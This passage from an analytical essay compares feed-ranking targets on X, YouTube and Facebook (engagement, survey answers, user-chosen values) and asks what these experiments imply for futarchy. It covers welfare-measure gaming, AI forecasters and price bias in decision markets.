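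Any loss of engagement was small. Participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in their desktop browsers, and the largest drop in that total, from Diverse Approval, was 18 seconds. On X, the ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones increased time spent by about 16%. (The paper's headline gain of 0.32 minutes on X matches its figure for the two bridging rankers combined, so the separate results are safer to use.) X's own ranking evidently didn't maximize the time these people spent there, so a platform can change its ranking target without losing use.

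In an experiment on X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down people's feeds. After ten days, the gap in warmth between the parties had narrowed by 2.1 degrees. But people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

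The fall in the experience index complicates the case for a new target more than the lost minutes do. It came mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both insert posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news can upset people and that content contradicting their views can be unpleasant. Add News reduced hostility between the parties the most, but it also worsened users' experience the most. It was an improvement if the aim is a calmer electorate, which many people would call a better goal than engagement, but it slightly reduced what users got out of their feeds.

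The effects might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, and creators had no reason to adapt to rankers that so few people used. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 completed the last survey.

### Ranking posts by the values they express

The researchers in both experiments decided what a better feed would contain, whereas Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let each user decide. Their system uses the language model GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly a post expresses each of 19 values, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's score is a weighted sum, as on X, but of these ratings instead of predicted actions.

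Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5. A post rated 4 for caring and 2 for power scores 3. A post rated 5 for caring and 6 for power scores 2, so it appears lower. The ratings are about as good as a person's. They differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual human raters differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

The researchers tested whether the settings had a visible effect by showing people two unlabelled versions of their own X feed and asking which one followed the chosen values. Guessing would give 50%. In the first study, of 141 people, the correct feed promoted one value the person held strongly, and participants identified it 76.1% of the time. In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several did so 61.5% of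 the time.

For the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values, the new order was almost unrelated to X's. The average rank correlation over 188 feeds was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see.

A correlation near zero doesn't show that a feed works against users' values, since that would give a negative correlation. Sorting the posts alphabetically would also give a figure near zero. X had also already picked the 200 or so posts in each pool from a much larger number, and the comparison leaves out any agreement between engagement and values at that stage. Participants never said whether they preferred the new feed. If people can barely tell a feed with their own settings from the standard one, as the low recognition rates suggest, they will find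 it hard to notice when the settings stop working.

### From clicks to survey answers on YouTube and Facebook

Large platforms have instead asked users about individual videos and predicted their answers. YouTube adopted this approach after using two other prediction targets.

YouTube first designed its recommendations to increase views, which it later said rewarded videos for attracting clicks. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos of people talking about the match before finding any footage of it, and each click counted as a success. YouTube reports that when it added watch time to the system in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, a large loss by the old measure.

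Watch time also had flaws. People stay up late watching videos they later regret. Or they sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes, an example a YouTube director gives in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube shifted its focus to satisfaction in 2016 and also judges satisfaction by likes, dislikes and shares.

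Few viewers answer YouTube's surveys, so the company trains a model on the answers it receives and uses it to estimate how everyone else would have answered. It checks the estimates against answers it kept out of the training data.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how such a model works on Facebook's short videos. Each day, Facebook asks some randomly chosen users how well the video they just saw matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta reduces each answer to a yes or a no, and a small model learns to predict it, mostly from the main ranker's existing predictions of the user's behaviour. It might learn, for instance, that users tend to answer yes for videos they will probably watch to the end and like, and no for videos they will probably watch but not like. Videos with a high predicted chance of a yes move up a little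 in the ranking, and those with a low chance move down.

Meta previously inferred people's interests with a simple rule. When the rule identified a video as a good match, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The small model predicts satisfaction from engagement predictions, so more accurate engagement predictions can also make it more accurate. For example, a platform can avoid recommending a video if it accurately predicts that someone will watch it to the end and then hide similar ones.

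### Which survey answers predict that users return

A platform is more likely to keep a new prediction target if it also brings people back. Meta says its interest model improved retention but gives no figure. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues give one for a similar system at Meta in *Retentive Relevance*. They compared three survey questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. They asked users whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it.

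A model that used only behaviour and background data predicted correctly in 78% of cases whether a user would come back the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. Adding either of the other two answers made no significant difference.

The team then trained a model to predict the answer about returning and used it to adjust the ranking. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. That is a little less than Instagram gained by giving weight to predicted shares outside the app. Complaints changed much more. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

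These results support the idea that a platform can use survey answers to please users and still gain visits. But they also show how the choice of question can lead the platform back to optimizing for engagement. A company that picks its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits would keep the one about returning and drop the one about whether the video was worth the time. Somebody who is trying to use the app less could truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. The answers to the two questions have a correlation of 0.63, so the question about returning still partly reflects whether users found the video worth their time. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week test can't establish longer-run benefits to users.

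### Sparse answers and people who don't respond

Tens of thousands of answers are very few for a service with so many users and videos, so nearly all of the model's predictions are guesses. Bakhshi and colleagues therefore act only on the more confident ones. They promote a video when the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76% and demote it when the chance is below 38%. They set the lower threshold so that about 60% of demotions would be correct, which means roughly two in five demoted videos would be ones the user wanted more of.

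People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of an app's users are light users, of whom 40% like what they see and 1% answer the survey. The other half are heavy users, of whom 80% like what they see and 4% answer. Among those who answer, 72% will like what they see, compared with 60% of all users. Meta corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. In the example, counting each light user's answer four times gives 60%.

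These weights can be based only on what the platform records, such as age, region and activity. If annoyed light users close the survey more often than contented ones, the corrected figure will still be too high.

### Accuracy under a better target

Survey answers are also a proxy, and a system can over-optimize for them. YouTube gives the example of viewers who report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. On such topics, it overrides satisfaction with a prediction from a model trained on human evaluators' judgements of which videos are misleading. Creators could also learn to get good ratings by flattering viewers, much as they learned to attract clicks.

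The earlier model with value and pull can show how much an imperfect survey would help. In its first example, an upgrade that added information only about pull lowered the top post's value from 2.01 to 1.25. Suppose the platform now ranks posts by predicted survey answers, and that these reflect all of a post's value plus some fraction of its pull, because users give a gripping video a few extra stars regardless of its value.

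| Fraction of pull in the target | Value of top post after the upgrade | Value if the ranker then learns everything about value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (engagement) | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 1.92 | 2.43 |
| 0 | 2.01 | 2.51 |

The same upgrade lowers the top post's value to users by 38% when the target is engagement, but by only 5% when the target contains a quarter of the pull. Perfectly predicting survey answers, unlike perfectly predicting engagement, leaves users better off than the old ranker did, as long as the answers contain less than three quarters of the pull. In this model, then, whether greater accuracy helps or harms users depends on what is predicted, and even a mediocre survey can be a good enough target for it to help.

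No published experiment tests this directly, which would require making predictions more accurate under both an engagement target and a survey target. Meta's Reels test comes closest, since its model predicted users' answers better than the old rule and ratings went up. But those ratings came from the kind of survey the model was trained to predict, so they would have risen even if the model had partly learned which videos pull users in. A stricter test would keep one survey question out of the ranking, such as whether the video was worth the user's time, and check whether answers to it also improved.

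## What carries over to decision markets

In futarchy, markets forecast an official measure of national welfare. More accurate forecasts help people only to the extent that the measure reflects what is good for them. The same is true when a feed predicts users' survey answers.

### Hanson's argument about measurement error

Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, raises this problem himself in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007). He explains that speculators would favour any policy that raises measured welfare. A policy can do that by raising real welfare or by raising the error, the amount by which measured welfare exceeds real welfare. The harm from a crude measure depends on how easily policies can push the error in a consistent direction.

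Suppose the welfare measure includes hospital waiting times. One bill would open new clinics, which would raise real welfare by 2 points without changing the measure's error. Another would pay hospitals to start timing each patient's wait later. The payments would lower real welfare by 1 point, but the later timing would make measured welfare 4 points too high. A forecaster who overlooks the change in timing expects the second bill to lower measured welfare by 1 point, so the bill fails. A better forecaster expects it to raise measured welfare by 3 points, so the bill becomes law. The error plays the same role here as pull does in the model of a feed.

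Hanson gives several reasons why this problem doesn't justify rejecting futarchy. Companies and schools already reward managers, salespeople and students on measures that differ from real performance, and the resulting problems often seem manageable. Governments run a similar risk when they learn from crude statistics in any other way. If economists recommend whatever policies accompanied high GDP in the past, ministers who follow their advice may also end up inflating GDP.

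The comparison with companies is only partly reassuring, because a sales manager who notices staff gaming their bonuses can overrule the formula, but in futarchy a proposal becomes law if the price difference is clear.

Another worry is that a formula will leave out values that are hard to measure, much as a teacher paid by test results may neglect everything else. Hanson replies that teachers do this because they dislike risky pay and choose how to spend effort nobody can observe. Speculators are roughly indifferent to risk and don't have to produce the results, so the measure can include a noisy estimate of anything important. For example, a loneliness survey might be wrong by 5 points in either direction. If the error is random, it is the same on average whether or not a policy passes, so it cancels out when traders compare the two forecasts. But a policy that changes how people answer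 the survey would still affect the comparison.

Hanson also argues that elections have the same weakness. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, a reply to the writer Sunil Suri, he says that politicians choose policies to win votes, that people game this too, and that every system has some measure of who wins. That is true, but some measures may be better than others. Voters can punish a government for a harm that nobody thought to put in a formula. But many voters know little about policy. Hanson's 2007 paper cites a finding that only 29% of US adults could name their member of Congress.

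### How people could game an official measure

*Issues with futarchy* (Lizka V, 2021) argues that a welfare measure has to trade off two weaknesses. If it covers subtle values, people can manipulate the measurement. If it includes only figures that are hard to manipulate, such as life expectancy or GDP, policies will raise those figures at the expense of everything else.

Suppose the measure includes a survey in which people rate their lives from 1 to 10. Firms that would gain from a higher score could bribe pollsters, influence who responds, or run social media campaigns that change what people mean by doing "well". For the second weakness, Lizka V gives the deliberately silly example of a law that makes people spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills to raise GDP. National accounts leave out gifts of cash, so this law wouldn't raise GDP. But if two neighbours who used to look after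 their own children start paying each other $100 to look after each other's, GDP rises by $200 with no more childcare than before.

Lizka V also asks what would happen if colleges cared only about their place in an official ranking. They might pay people to apply, hire extra lecturers to teach one small class each, or build terrible gyms. The committee in charge could keep improving its criteria, but colleges might then close every department whose graduates earn too little. The example is extreme because it assumes that colleges have no other aims, but traders in a decision market also have little reason to care about anything outside the measure.

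To protect the welfare measure, Hanson proposes having independent agencies measure welfare and barring markets from approving proposals that would substantially change how they do it. This would stop the hospital bill, but probably not a tax break for paid childcare, which changes what people do without changing how welfare is measured. Lizka V considers letting courts punish attempts to manipulate the measure, but expects that to be very hard.

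Traders may also try to influence the facts on which their bets depend. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) argues that existing markets already create strong incentives to corrupt information. In response to worries about manipulation, Hanson argues that prices become more accurate when traders expect someone to manipulate them. But his argument addresses false prices, and if someone has bribed the pollsters, an accurate price will include the effect of the bribe.

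### Matching the parts of a feed to a decision market

| In a feed | In futarchy |
|---|---|
| Post | Proposed policy |
| Predicted engagement | Market price, which forecasts measured welfare if the policy passes |
| Recorded engagement | Official measure of welfare |
| Weights on likes, replies and so on | Weights on income, health and so on |
| Creator | Proposer |
| User | Citizen |

Creators usually want an audience, so the ranking itself rewards them, whereas proposers want the effects of their law and need only enough measured welfare to get it passed. For example, a construction firm that wants a road that would lower real welfare by 2 points could add an unrelated clause that raises the error in measured welfare by 3 points. Traders would then correctly forecast a 1-point gain in measured welfare, and the firm would get its road. Creators who add tricks up to the limit of what users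 will accept behave in much the same way.

The other parts match more closely, but the two systems differ in how they make choices, measure results and correct mistakes. The evidence from recommenders is too pessimistic about futarchy if a difference makes proxy damage less likely or less severe there, and too optimistic if it makes the damage more likely or more severe.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

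AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024.

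Results against current human opponents are similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. This difference could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

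AI forecasters also trade. One founder told the blogger Scott Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). Many of the most profitable accounts on Polymarket, a rival exchange, appear to be automated (Chepkova, *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, 2026). Some of their profits come from trading quickly and exploiting inconsistent prices, which takes little forecasting skill.

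It is less clear how much AI would improve a busy market's prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026) found that, after allowing for the large number of forecasters, no forecaster with enough results to test had clearly beaten that price by August 2026. AI may therefore make more difference to questions that few people bet on, such as the effects of an obscure bill.

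Existing prediction markets mostly don't guide policy. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi is bet on sports, according to Asterisk (2026). Researchers have built experimental markets in which every trader is an AI agent (*Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, 2026), but no country uses such a market to choose its laws.

Futarchy would also need conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Several companies already sell these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

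### Choosing between two options or many

A feed ranks hundreds or thousands of posts, whereas a vote on a single bill has only two options. The better of two random draws from a bell curve averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 averages 2.51. In the worked model of a feed, the upgrade that detected only pull lowered the value of the top post by about 0.75 standard deviations. With two options, the same upgrade lowers the value of the chosen option by 0.17 standard deviations, from 0.45 to 0.28.

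The loss is still 38%, so having fewer options reduces the harm here but doesn't turn it into a benefit. It can do so if value peaks at a moderate level of the measure. In the earlier example with such a peak, greater accuracy began to harm users once predicted and actual engagement correlated at 0.69. With two options and the same assumptions, greater accuracy always helps, because the higher-scoring of two options is seldom far beyond the peak. The recommender evidence is therefore too pessimistic about a single yes-or-no decision.

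AI could remove much of this advantage. A proposer could ask a language model for 100 versions of a bill, forecast the market price of each, and submit the one with the highest forecast. The final vote would still be between yes and no, but the proposer would already have selected from 100 options based on measured welfare. With 1,000 versions, the best would average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, up from 2.51 with 100. Versions of the same bill probably differ less than posts in a feed do, so each standard deviation would represent a smaller change. But a bad law can stay in force for decades, far longer than a bad post stays on a user's screen.

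Better forecasts could also lead the market to decide more proposals. Hanson would adopt a proposal only if prices favoured it clearly and for some time, because prices fluctuate for reasons unrelated to policy. Most decisions are too small to have a detectable effect on national welfare, so he suggests grouping them into general rules or using more specific measures. If AI traders made prices less erratic, smaller effects would become detectable, including small effects on the error.

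### Measuring welfare years later

A platform records a click within seconds, before the user knows whether the post was worth reading. A welfare measure can be taken years later, after people have experienced most of a policy's effects. For example, a government could boost this year's incomes by neglecting its bridges, but a measure covering 20 years would include the repairs. In this respect, the recommender evidence is too pessimistic, because a delayed measure can be a much better proxy.

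The delay makes forecasting harder, however. Ranking models learn from billions of recorded reactions, whereas very few comparable policies have a known 20-year outcome. Traders also have less reason to correct mistakes. Lizka V points out that a 10% error in a price is worth correcting if the bet pays out in a year, but not if it pays out in 20, because the gain would then be less than 0.5% a year. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) studies one possible remedy, which is to pay interest on the money tied up in bets. It uses markets with ten traders run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

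Even with a long measurement period, a policy that raised welfare for 20 years and then lowered it for a century could pass, because few traders would hold a bet long enough to profit from the decline. Hanson replies that every form of government has to estimate long-term effects and that critics haven't shown futarchy would do worse.

The delay could also affect which kind of accuracy improves first. Economists can estimate fairly well how much GDP will rise if people start paying for childcare they used to do themselves. It is much harder to estimate how a school reform will affect people's lives in 20 years. If AI forecasters learned to predict changes in the error well before they could predict changes in real welfare, they would resemble the ranker that learned to detect only pull. The recommender evidence would then be too optimistic, because a ranker trained on recorded reactions probably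 learns something about both value and pull.

### Who can change the measure

A platform earns money from the engagement it measures, so switching to a better target costs it money. Facebook, for instance, adopted a weaker version of its "bad for the world" test after the strict version reduced visits. A legislature doesn't earn money from a higher welfare index, so it should find it easier to admit that the index is wrong.

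Hanson suggests that representatives could begin with a measure such as GDP and improve it gradually. Supporters of a change would point to real or imagined decisions that the new measure gets right and the old one gets wrong, and opponents would look for decisions where the new measure does worse. Agencies would keep calculating the old measures until all bets on them had paid out.

He would also keep markets from changing the definition of welfare. For example, if a treaty required two countries to count each other's welfare, representatives would have to approve that part separately. Instagram has no such separation, because an automated search sets its ranking weights according to how often people return.

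For these reasons, the recommender evidence is too pessimistic about decision markets, though politics could reduce their advantage. Representatives might add a term to the welfare measure that rewards building a particular road, and Hanson would ask courts to strike down such terms. Lizka V suggests that voters could become attached to values they had formally adopted, which would make the measure harder to change. A legislature would also have to notice that the measure was failing. Citizens would find it hard to judge how much one law among hundreds had affected their lives, whereas X's users can rate individual posts.

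### When prices don't reflect cause and effect

Platforms run randomised tests to check whether an update causes more visits. But in a decision market, the two forecasts being compared may differ for reasons other than the policy.

Suppose the welfare measure will be 110 if the economy is strong and 90 if it is weak, and a road toll would lower it by 2 points either way. If the government will introduce the toll only when it learns that the economy is strong, the correct prices are 108 with the toll and 90 without it. The toll then appears to raise welfare by 18 points, although it actually lowers it by 2.

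In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson says this problem is rare and arises only when decision makers use information that the prices don't reflect. He recommends either letting the market decide directly or letting the decision makers trade, and making clear exactly when the decision will happen.

The timing matters even in a simple market. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson's reply to the blogger Dynomight, discusses an experiment with two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always landed heads and a 41% chance of being one that always landed tails. Traders would learn which it was a day before the market closed. The organiser would then flip the coin with the higher price, pay out on heads, and refund bets on the other coin.

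Traders reasonably bid coin B far above coin A, because if B turned out to be the tails coin, the market would choose A and they would get their money back. By the time the market closed, everyone knew whether B was the tails coin, and the prices were right.

The market can choose badly if the decision might come before the truth is known. Suppose the decision and the discovery are equally likely to come first. A bet on coin B that pays $1 is then worth about 74 cents, so if the decision came first, the market would choose B over the slightly better coin A. It would choose B even if B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin.

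Hanson accepts that such prices are biased, but he says a well-designed market can avoid setting prices before information arrives that could change the decision. If the date of the decision is uncertain, he would open a market just before each possible date and include waiting as an option.

He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise accept. Even a proposal otherwise certain to win would then sometimes fail by chance, which would give traders a fair basis for forecasting what happens if it isn't adopted. He acknowledges that the forecast of what happens if it is adopted could still be biased. Some critics think that letting the market decide is not enough, because traders may treat the market's approval of an expensive policy as a sign that other traders expect good times.

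AI forecasters might be able to estimate causal effects more directly. Alexander describes how they could make separate forecasts for many combinations of conditions, such as a war or a weak economy, and then change only the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on causal questions in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes.

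The recommender evidence understates one risk of decision markets. Improvements in ranking have usually raised the engagement that platforms were aiming for, but a decision market with biased prices could adopt policies that lower even its own measure of welfare. That forecasting failure would add to any harm caused by optimizing an imperfect measure.

### Leaving a platform or a country

Users who dislike a feed can delete the app in seconds. That limits how much harm the feed can do them, if they notice the harm and can break the habit. It also gives the platform a reason to correct its ranking, because it loses engagement when users leave. Moving to another country usually means finding a new job and home and getting permission to stay, so citizens would put up with far more before leaving. The recommender evidence therefore understates the risk of a bad welfare measure, which could do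 much more damage before people escaped it.

Citizens can vote for representatives who promise to change the measure, which is more influence than most users have over a ranking formula. But laws passed under the old measure would stay in force until somebody proposed repealing them and traders clearly expected repeal to raise welfare under the new measure.
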